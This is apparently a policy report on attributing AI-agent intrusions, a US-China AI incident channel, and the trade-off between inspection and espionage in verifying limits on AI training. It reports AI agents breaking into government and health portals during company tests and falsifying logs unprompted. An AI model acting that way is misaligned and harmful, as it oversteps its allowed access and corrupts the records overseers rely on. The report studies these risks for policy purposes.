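The delays before disclosure are a separate problem, because a government cannot warn another about an intrusion that the company responsible has not yet noticed. Hugging Face did not learn who had attacked it until four days after its own announcement, and as much as three or four months passed between Anthropic's earliest intrusion and its statement.

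### Tracing an intrusion to its source

Attribution involves finding the machines an intruder used, then the people or company operating them, and finally any government that gave the orders. An investigator can be certain about the machines and still have little idea about the government.

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An agent that attacks a foreign portal against its developer's wishes falls well outside that rule. Many governments also accept that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. That principle could matter if a company told its government about an agent that was still active in a foreign network and the government did nothing.

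Investigators combine several kinds of evidence, most of which AI tools can weaken.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How AI tools weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses and servers | Who rented or controlled the machines | Operators of Artex can and do change their apparent addresses |
| Tools and code | A match with earlier operations | Many groups run the same public tool, and models can write new code for each attack |
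| Language and working hours | Where the operators live | Agents work at any hour and in any language |
| Accounts with a model's provider | Instructions, payments and identity | Attackers steal other people's accounts, or run a downloaded model themselves |
| Choice of targets | What the operator wanted | Agents can attack hundreds of organisations at once, including some of no interest to the operator |
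| Informants and intercepted messages | Who gave the order | Little effect, but governments seldom publish this evidence |

The most obvious problem for attribution is that different groups can use the same tool. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a Chinese state group broke into a network. If Chinese state groups used a certain tool in 80 per cent of their intrusions and everyone else used it in 1 per cent of theirs, finding the tool would raise that probability to almost 99 per cent. If the tool then became public and the shares changed to 40 and 30 per cent, finding it would raise the probability to only 57 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the example shows why the use of Artex is weak evidence of who breached the American agencies.

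When hackers use a commercial model, its provider has their instructions on record and may hold much better evidence than a victim who sees only the resulting traffic. Anthropic could study what GTG-1002 asked Claude to do, and it based its attribution on the group's digital infrastructure and other clues. China denies involvement in hacking, and outsiders cannot check most of what Anthropic saw.

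Lee (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues in *Dark models* that this advantage is disappearing as hackers move to Chinese models, whose makers do not report misuse. Lee cites a July 2026 attack on Taiwan in which up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems over four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream, which analysed the attack, could not determine which model the hackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not name a source.

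Stolen accounts can also mislead investigators. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon found a campaign in which hackers stole credentials for AI models and used them to search for more credentials. Anyone who traced those requests through the model's provider would find the victim of the earlier theft.

Investigators' older methods still work when a group makes mistakes over many years. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains of a scanning platform and a relay service that a Chinese contractor group had built. The department connected the group to a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and armed forces. The operation in that case, which Lee also describes, had run since 2018. An agent that appears for four days and never returns leaves investigators much less evidence.

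An accident at an AI company can look like a state attack because both may involve hundreds of coordinated processes, skilled use of stolen credentials, powerful computers in a rival's territory and an effort to hide the evidence. The agents at Hugging Face falsified logs without being told to, though investigators usually take this as a sign of guilty intent. A government target doesn't prove that a state was responsible, since an agent looking for information that might help with its task can end up in a government database.

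### The Medicare breach as a dispute between rivals

Australia and the United States are allies that share intelligence every day. When Australia announced the breach, it blamed an OpenAI agent, not the American government. If the two countries had been rivals, Australia might have blamed the government instead.

The portal's operators notice an unfamiliar program reading health data and trace it to machines that an American company controls. Medical records are useful to spies because the records can show which officials have an illness or addiction they want to keep secret. An intelligence service might well rent machines from a technology company, so the addresses are as consistent with American spying as with an accident.

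Australia asks Washington for an explanation. American officials check with their intelligence agencies, find no such operation and deny involvement. The denial is sincere, because the company has not yet discovered that its agent was responsible. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI reached that conclusion a week after the attack ended. When the company comes forward, Washington has to amend its denial, and the new account looks like a story officials invented after being caught.

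The company could share the agent's instructions and a record of its actions to show that nobody had sent it to the portal. But a rival would suspect a forgery, and after the Hugging Face incident it could point out that an agent's own logs may be false. A complete record would also reveal how the company tests its models and what they can do, and the company would be giving this information to the government it most wants to keep it from. This is another instance of the transparency-security trade-off.

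Australia would have to rely on less direct signs. An agent that copied particular ministers' files would look like a spy's tool, while one that also attacked targets of no intelligence value would look more like an accident. The most persuasive sign of an accident would be a warning that arrived before Australia had noticed anything, although a spy service that expected to be caught might send one too. Under an agreement like Daley's, chip records could confirm that the company had been training or testing a model at the time, but they would not show what the agent had done outside the data centre.

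None of this proves that the breach was an accident, and a government may have to act before the evidence improves. It could close the portal and wait, which would affect few people other than its users. It could also retaliate by breaking into American systems. If the original breach was an accident, American officials would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack, and each government would believe that the other had started it.

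### The US-China channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials discussed this problem in New York on 20 September 2026, a few days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The two governments announced a channel after the summit.

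The White House fact sheet of 25 September says the United States and China "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's text, published the next day, is almost identical but uses "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Both texts announce a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

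Bessent said in November that the channel should let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

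Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The agreement also would not cover an agent that breaks into a portal during a company's test.

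It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. UDN, a Taiwanese newspaper group, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as planned, and no confirmation has surfaced that officials then met. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was a separate meeting.

The US and Chinese governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, called for the governments to agree on definitions of serious risk, reporting deadlines, the information to share and consequences for failing to report.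 These proposals go further than anything in the published American text.

Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold seems better for preventing misunderstandings, because a harmless intrusion into a sensitive system can still look like spying, though it would produce many more reports.

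Triolo adds that each country would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Such rules may matter more than the communication line between the two governments, given that OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents' work.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a simpler version of the problem in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. Each government controlled its own weapons and would normally know if one had gone missing. However, private companies run most AI agents, so the government responsible may learn about an intrusion from the victim.

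A channel could still settle some practical matters within hours. One side could confirm that a company's AI agent was responsible, say that the company had stopped it, and list the other systems it had reached. The victim could then check part of this against its own records. A channel could not prove that the government was not involved in the intrusion, and it would be nearly useless against deliberate espionage, since a state will not report its own spies. It also does not help if nobody answers, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

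Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two governments protect sensitive information. The most useful warning would identify the model, the systems it entered and the weakness it exploited. But the recipient's own hackers would learn from the same details what the model can do and where to attack next.

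## Why inspection can serve espionage

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to do many of the inspections. UNSCOM borrowed staff and equipment from governments, and the United States supplied a large share of both. This help made the inspections possible but also gave American intelligence a way into a country where it had few sources.

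### Spying under cover of UNSCOM

UNSCOM watched some Iraqi sites through cameras that sent pictures to Baghdad over radio relay stations. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that some of the American technicians who installed and serviced this network were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the relay equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. The newspaper, which relied on unnamed government employees and classified documents, said the operation lasted three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. UNSCOM itself also eavesdropped, with help from several governments, to learn how Iraqi security officers moved evidence before inspectors arrived.

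In December 1998 American and British forces struck about 100 targets in Iraq over four nights. Many belonged to the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. According to press reports, intelligence gathered under cover of the inspections had helped planners choose targets. American officials denied using UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government, and Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anyone. Butler's denial is compatible with the Post's report, since UNSCOM would not have known about the operation.

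Iraq had complained about spies for years. It expelled the American inspectors in November 1997 and stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in the autumn of 1998. After the air strikes that followed, it refused to let the inspectors back in, and UN weapons inspections did not resume until November 2002.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that Iraq obstructed weapons inspections to protect Saddam Hussein, not its weapons. Investigators found after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding those programmes and guarding Saddam, who lived in palaces big enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors who searched the office or the palaces would learn how to reach him, at a time when the United States was helping his opponents plot against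 him. The CIA had reportedly used earlier inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces or the security office.

Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the danger of spying, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The evidence that Saddam feared spying is strong, but the claim about the war is harder to accept, because an American government that wanted to remove him for other reasons might have invaded anyway.

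### A minimum and a maximum for monitoring

Weapons are expensive, so two rivals should both gain if they agree not to build them and settle their disputes on the terms an arms race would have produced anyway. Coe and Vaynman find it incomplete to explain the lack of such agreements by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, as is usually done, because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect its weapons programs. They set out to explain why states so often refuse inspection.

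Their model has two states, one that could arm and one that monitors it. In each period the monitor either offers a settlement or starts a conflict, which may mean war, sanctions, limited strikes or building weapons in response. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it decides whether to try to arm. An attempt costs money and may not succeed in that period. If the attempt fails, the monitor may detect it, and is more likely to do so if the other state is open to monitoring. But what the monitor sees may help it in a conflict, for example by showing which bases are weakly defended.

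An agreement must therefore meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, detection must be likely enough that the monitored state expects to lose by cheating. Under the security requirement, monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitor would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Transparency sets a minimum level of monitoring, and security sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two states cannot agree, even though an agreement would leave both better off.

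In Coe and Vaynman's model, if openness gave the monitor no military advantage, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They acknowledge that this is counterintuitive. Suppose one state could acquire a decisive weapon quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slow state would see the cheating at once and respond just as slowly as it would have without an agreement. It would be no worse off for having signed, and until then both states would have saved the cost of an arms race.

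### The model in symbols

The model has an inequality for each requirement. The symbols below are slightly simpler than the original ones.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The weight each side gives to the next period compared with the present one |
| λ | The chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period |
| k | The cost of an attempt |
| τc, τo | The chance of detecting an unsuccessful attempt when the state is closed (c) or open (o) |
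| Wn | What the monitored state gets from a conflict once it is newly armed |
| Ao | What the monitor gets from a conflict while the other state is open |
| Vc | What the monitored state gets if there is no agreement |
| PA, PB | What the monitor (A) and the monitored state (B) get after the monitor catches cheating |
| S | The joint gain from keeping the agreement, 1/(1 − δ) − PA − PB |

The transparency requirement is:

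δ[λ + τo(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(Wn − PB)

The left side is what a cheat stands to lose. S is the most the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance, and the bracket is the chance that cheating comes to light, either because the attempt succeeds and everyone sees the new weapon or because it fails and the monitor detects it. The right side is the gain from cheating, calculated as the chance of success times the advantage of being armed over being caught, minus the cost of trying.

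The security requirement is:

1 + δAo − k + δ[λWn + (1 − λ)Vc] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here the left side is the total the two states could get by breaking the agreement openly. The monitor could use what it has learned to start a conflict in the next period, an option worth δAo. The monitored state could shut out the inspectors and start arming at once. It would give up k, and in the next period it would be either newly armed or back in a world without an agreement. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two have already divided. The right side is the value of lasting peace. If that value is less than the left side, no division of it can keep both states in the agreement.

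An invented example shows how narrow the range between these limits can be. Let δ be 0.9, which makes lasting peace worth 10 in total. Let λ be 0.4, and let k and τc both be 0.1. A conflict gives the monitor 4 and the monitored state 3, so it destroys 3 of the 10. A newly armed state gets 8 from a conflict. Without an agreement, the monitor would choose conflict.

Without inspectors, the left side of the transparency requirement is 0.9 × 0.46 × 3, or 1.24, and the right side is 0.36 × 5 − 0.1, or 1.7. The agreement fails because a state gains more by cheating than by complying. Inspectors would raise the chance of detection, but suppose that opening up also shifts conflict value of a(τo − τc) from the monitored state to the monitor, where a measures how severe the transparency-security trade-off is.

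| Severity (a) | Minimum τo | Maximum τo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 1 | Agreement possible over a wide range |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1 | Agreement possible over a slightly smaller range |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.66 | Agreement possible in a very narrow range |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.47 | No agreement possible |

The range disappears when a reaches about 2.1. As a rises, the maximum falls because the monitor has more to gain from a conflict. The minimum rises because a monitor in a stronger position concedes less, which leaves the other state with a worse bargain and more reason to arm. At a = 2 an agreement is possible in theory, but no negotiator could design inspections precise enough to detect cheating between 61 and 66 per cent of the time.

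In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman also analyse a version in which both states can arm and monitor each other. The results are similar, and a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent an agreement.

Some of the model's assumptions are less realistic. It has no false alarms, and Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent ones would make agreements harder to keep. This matters for AI because current backdoor detectors sometimes flag clean AI models. The model also assumes that each state knows every value except whether the other is secretly arming. In Iraq, however, Washington was largely unaware of how dangerous the inspections looked to Saddam. Two states could therefore fail to agree even when a workable range exists, because one has misjudged the other's risk.

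### Warships, missiles and nuclear tests

Coe and Vaynman expect that rivals can reach an agreement without inspections if a state can check compliance well enough by its own means. If it cannot, the rivals can still reach an agreement that includes inspections, provided these would reveal little besides compliance. Coe and Vaynman expect no agreement if inspections are necessary but would reveal too much.

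The Washington naval treaty of 1922 and the London naval treaty of 1930 limited large warships but did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. The British Admiralty thought inspections to check the number of ships or the size of their guns were "clearly unnecessary".

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Factories that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Such inspections were feasible, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament after 1919 and both Britain and France thought this had worked. But Britain refused to accept permanent inspection at home. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low and that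 Britain was safe only while other countries did not know this. If France found out, it might stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials feared that inspections would show Japan how weakly the Philippines were defended.

Britain's example shows that a state may refuse inspection to hide how little it has, even if it is complying and has no secret weapon to protect.

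In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers, with inspections on each side's territory. The Soviet Union refused. American officials did not want the inspections either, since Soviet visitors might learn about the design of US warheads. Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, which relied on satellites for verification. The treaty limited launch silos and submarines because satellites could count those but not the missiles themselves.

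Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this success. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and a different co-author, Volpe, attribute the clearer American intelligence estimates to a growing difference between Soviet military missiles and space rockets, not to better cameras. In the early 1960s the two used the same boosters and launch pads, so even a clear photograph could not show what a rocket was for. By 1971 the military missiles were in underground silos, while the rockets that launched spacecraft were larger and left from well-known sites. Better satellites and more distinct rockets would both have made it easier to check compliance without inspectors, so SALT I supports the general theory without showing which mattered more.

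Verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required inspectors, because the missiles it banned moved on vehicles and could be hidden from satellites. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory. As an agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth aircraft and radar. The CIA wanted to give up on-site inspections altogether.

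The final treaty of 1987 allowed permanent monitoring at the gates of one production site in each country and short-notice inspections of other listed sites. At the Soviet factory, an X-ray device measured only enough of each missile to show whether it was a banned type. Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed, which suggests that they closely watched what it collected. Vaynman and Volpe add that the treaty ended inspections after a set period, which limited how much either side could learn.

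The change on the Soviet side came less from technology than from political leaders, who had decided by 1986 that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections. The head of the General Staff warned the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, but its political members overruled him. Coe and Vaynman count this as a new judgement that the trade-off was mild. It was also a victory of one group of leaders over another, so the severity of the trade-off depended partly on who was assessing it.

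The theory fits the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests less well. The Soviet Union, which had long argued that compulsory inspections would lead to espionage, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

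Suppose that 50 suspicious tremors occurred each year, one of them a secret test, and that inspectors chose at random which ones to visit. Three visits a year would give them a 6 per cent chance of reaching that year's test site, and seven would give them a 14 per cent chance. Over five years, the chance of at least one such visit would be 27 per cent with three a year and 53 per cent with seven. By this rough calculation, the four extra inspections would have added real deterrence, though inspectors who chose the most suspicious tremors would do better under either plan. But four more trips a year to the sites of possible earthquakes seem unlikely to have revealed enough to change the military balance. Fear of espionage can explain why Moscow wanted few inspections, but it probably doesn't explain why the two governments failed to settle on five.

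### The explanation from domestic politics

Daley takes another explanation from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification. In Gallagher's account, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable opinion about whether a treaty is verifiable, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Opponents of a treaty can keep raising the standard for verification.

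During the test-ban debate, American opponents pointed to "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the tremor. This could work in principle, but estimates of how well depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the construction of the cavity and the other signs a cheat would leave. The science alone did not dictate a standard for judging the treaty. Opponents used the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty, while supporters stressed how difficult such a test would be and what would happen to a country caught trying.

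Coe and Vaynman answer that these disputes depend on the transparency-security trade-off. If inspections carried no risk, both governments could end the dispute by accepting as much monitoring as the most suspicious senator or general demanded. They also doubt that Soviet refusals came from habit or ideology, since in 1959 Moscow accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect.

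This answer works for critics who sincerely want more certainty, but less well for those who oppose a treaty for other reasons, because they can always find another way a cheat might escape detection. Coe and Vaynman report that Washington sometimes demanded inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame. A government that demands inspections therefore does not always want an agreement. Espionage and domestic politics probably reinforced each other in most of these cases, and the historical record is not enough to fully separate their effects. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though this figure does not measure how much of the spending came from fear of inspection.

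### Where AI fits among other technologies

Some technologies are harder to inspect safely than others. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else an inspector would see. They applied the variables to 24 weapons technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time.

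| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Best prospects, as for long-range missiles since 1970 | Limited agreements, as for warships and combat aircraft |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as for nuclear material | A "dead zone", as for cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970 |

Nuclear energy shows how an agreement can survive when civilian and military uses look alike. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need close access. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and most of the armed forces, so inspectors learn little there about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they did not warn of any wider military danger.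 They also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Satellites fell into the dead zone, where weapons are hard to tell from civilian technology and inspections would reveal too much. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, without success. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, and the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. Inspections might have settled such questions, but by then satellites supported so many military operations that the Reagan administration considered what inspectors could learn an unacceptable risk. The only major agreement on a dead-zone technology was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

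Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one until someone examines its inner workings, and states will not allow such an examination because many other systems rely on the same methods. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

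Their study is less informative about agreements that count compute. They left out technologies that serve only as components of weapons, such as the microprocessor in a rocket, so they did not test limits on chips. A rule that covers every training run above a certain size also avoids the question they consider hardest, because an inspector would need to know how much computation took place, not whether it was for a weapon or a chatbot. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when governments could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles so that nobody had to tell an army lorry from a civilian one, but that would have crippled the civilian economy. Declaring large training runs, as in the agreement that Daley describes, would do much less economic damage because developers could still carry them out.

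Such a rule would move large training runs out of the dead zone and closer to warships, which are easy to recognise but surrounded by other secrets. For weapons like these, states have usually relied on their own intelligence or restricted where and when inspectors could go. Inspectors would still have to confirm the amount of computation inside buildings that hold much else.

### What an inspector would see in a data centre

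Daley thinks large computing clusters fall between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where the same vessel can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Some features of data centres ease the trade-off between transparency and security, while others worsen it.

| Feature | Effect on the trade-off | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large buildings with heavy demand for power and cooling | Milder | Satellites can find them, so an inspection does not reveal a secret location |
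| Few suppliers of advanced chips | Milder | Sales records can support part of the count without anyone entering the site |
| Civilian owners and a free press | Milder | The site holds fewer state secrets, and much about it is already public |
| Shared use by companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies | More severe | Records of chip use can reveal military or intelligence work |
| Model weights and training methods on the same machines | More severe | Access that confirms the size of a training run may also expose what it produced |
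| Chips that can switch quickly between tasks | More severe | Occasional visits miss too much, so monitoring has to be almost continuous |

To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are calculating. In Daley's view, the same information would show how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work.

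A leak from a data centre could do more harm than most leaks from a missile factory, since a copied model is ready to use. Inspections would conflict with the strictest security measures for AI developers, and a company that lets in a rival's inspectors weakens its protection against the attackers it fears most.

The trade-off may also differ between the two countries. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be more severe for a closed state, where inspectors might learn about corruption, economic weakness or divisions within the government as well as weapons. This helps explain why the United States asked for inspections during the Cold War and the Soviet Union resisted them. With AI, it is less clear which country faces the more severe trade-off. China's political system is more closed, but if American companies have the more advanced models, they have more to lose from a visit. A severe trade-off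 for either state is enough to prevent a mutual agreement, so American openness would not make up for Chinese secrecy, or the reverse.

Opening only some sites to inspectors can reduce the danger. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice, arguing that access to the bases would have helped the United States plan an attack. An AI agreement could similarly open commercial data centres and leave military ones closed. It would then be safer to accept but easier to evade, unless satellites and chip records showed that the closed sites were too small for a large training run.

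Coe and Vaynman also consider having a third party carry out inspections and report only whether each state was complying. This would remove the trade-off if both states trusted the inspectors, but American intelligence infiltrated UNSCOM, which was such a body. Spies could infiltrate a technical secretariat for AI in the same way.

### When better analysis makes agreement harder

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that whether better monitoring technology makes agreements easier depends on how it is used. When a state can observe more from outside, as with small commercial satellites, it needs fewer inspections and agreements become more likely. When the technology works inside the other state's facilities, both sides must be able to confirm what it collects, which Vaynman calls "demonstrable control". A fixed camera offers a good deal of this control because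 the parties can set its resolution and direction. A human inspector offers less, because the host can confiscate the inspector's notes but can't stop them from looking around or find out what they remember.

AI analysis offers very little demonstrable control, because the monitoring state will not want to reveal how its algorithms work and may not fully understand them itself. The monitored state used to have a reasonable idea of which facts to hide, but it now has to worry that a rival could combine many harmless details into something damaging. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* also discusses how AI could help a cheat to fake images or fool the software that examines them. Its examples come from the systems of 2021, which made strange mistakes with unfamiliar data. Today's systems are far more capable, so there is more reason to worry about what they could infer.

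Daley applied this argument to limits on AI in August 2026. Suppose a data centre reports only the total work its chips have done each week. Over a year, these totals could show how often a developer runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. A rival that compared the totals with electricity use, satellite images, job advertisements and published research might work out when the next model was due. Data that seems harmless today may reveal more in five years, since the rival can keep it and analyse it again with better tools. The monitored state therefore has to judge each disclosure by what future systems might extract from it.

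Daley describes the result as a feedback loop. A government that fears such inferences restricts what it reports, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's officials and politicians who must approve the agreement cite this uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof. This requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the first government's fear of espionage. Faster progress in training methods adds to the pressure by eroding any fixed threshold.

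In the model, better analysis can hurt or help an agreement, depending on whether it adds more to the military value of inside access or to what the monitor learns from outside. In the invented example, raising a from 2 to 3 leaves no level of openness that works, so AI tools that let the monitor draw that much more military value from the same access would make the agreement impossible. But the same tools might also improve what the monitor learns without access. If they raised τc from 0.1 to 0.39, the two states could agree without inspectors, and the size of a would no longer matter. With data centres, the harmful effect looks more likely for now, because outsiders can find a large site much more easily than they can tell what its chips are doing.

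The range of τo that the example allows also depends on how much a successful cheat would gain from a conflict. With a = 1, the example allows any τo from 0.46 upwards if the cheat would get 8, but only values between 0.75 and 0.81 if it would get 9. A government that expects a small lead in AI to become decisive would therefore need much better monitoring, and could tolerate much less disclosure, than one that expects rivals to catch up.

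No AI agreement exists yet, so no one has observed Daley's feedback loop in one, and its strength is a matter of judgement. Parts of the loop have precedents. In the test-ban debate, domestic critics used uncertainty to raise the standard of proof, and in Iraq, fear of espionage led to restrictions that deepened suspicion. Daley's new claim is that improving the monitoring tools could make both problems worse.

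Daley expects only to slow the loop, not to break it. One proposal is to design monitoring so that the inspected side can confirm that the system passes on the compliance result and as little else as possible. Engineers are now trying to do this. Another is for the two countries to test monitoring methods together before either has a negotiating position to defend, measuring both what the methods detect and what else they reveal. An international Group of Scientific Experts did something similar for nuclear tests, spending two decades developing and trying out ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI technology would change too much in twenty years, so an AI version would need much shorter cycles, starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

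## Checking AI limits without exposing secrets

Researchers are trying to design checks that would show a rival whether a developer has kept to an agreement, while revealing as little else as possible. One example is the agreement Daley describes, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a Chinese company declares a run of 2 × 10^26, using 100,000 chips at one site. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an NVIDIA H100 achieves in practice, the run will take about 58 days. The American government wants to verify the declaration, while the company wants to keep its model, methods and data secret.

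### Four questions about one training run

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four questions:

- Did the company carry out the training it declared?
- Did that training obey the agreement's rules?
- Does declared work account for all the chip time at known sites?
- Does the country have large clusters that it has not declared?

A verifier with satisfactory answers to all four questions can conclude that no large-scale use of AI chips broke the rules. "Large-scale" means the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months, so the scheme does not cover smaller projects.

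Each question covers a different way to cheat. The company might declare a smaller model than the one it trains. It might describe its training honestly but break a rule and hope nobody notices, for instance by including banned biological data. It might also run a secret project on the declared chips, or on chips at a hidden site. The rules in Daley's agreement are easy to apply because they set no limit on size and require only that the company declare the run and allow monitoring.

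A cheat has to fool the verifier on only one question and will choose the easiest. Suppose the verifier would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time, a broken rule 90 per cent, secret work at a known site 85 per cent and a hidden cluster 20 per cent. A well-informed cheat would build the hidden cluster, so the system would have about a 20 per cent chance of catching it. Better equipment at the declared site would not improve that chance, but finding 60 per cent of hidden clusters would triple it.

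The exception is a cheat who splits a violation between known and hidden sites so that each part is small enough to escape notice. Baker and colleagues suggest setting stricter limits for each part of the check than for the whole, for example half the size.

### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible methods into six "layers". Any one layer could in principle be enough to answer all four questions, so an agreement that used several would have backups.

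| Layer | What the verifier sees | What else it could learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the models, data and code that ran | Weights and methods, if the chip's protection fails | Basic versions are on sale, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or servers, or hashes of that data | Training methods, users' prompts, weights in transit | Simple taps exist, but nobody has a complete way to interpret the data |
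| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic emissions | When the site is busy, how often chips fail, how much capacity is spare | Sensors could fit existing sites, but the analysis is unfinished |
| Whistleblowers | Reports of violations from staff | Other secrets those employees know | Programmes could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Answers to agreed questions | Secrets that slip out, and which employees hold them | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
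| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, copied files, agents' reports | Anything its spies can reach | In use already, without any agreement |

Security features in the chips offer the most precise evidence. With "secure boot", a chip starts only with approved system software, and that software can make the chip sign a record of everything it runs. But the verifier has to rely on a chip that its rival owns and may have designed. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Replacing even 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

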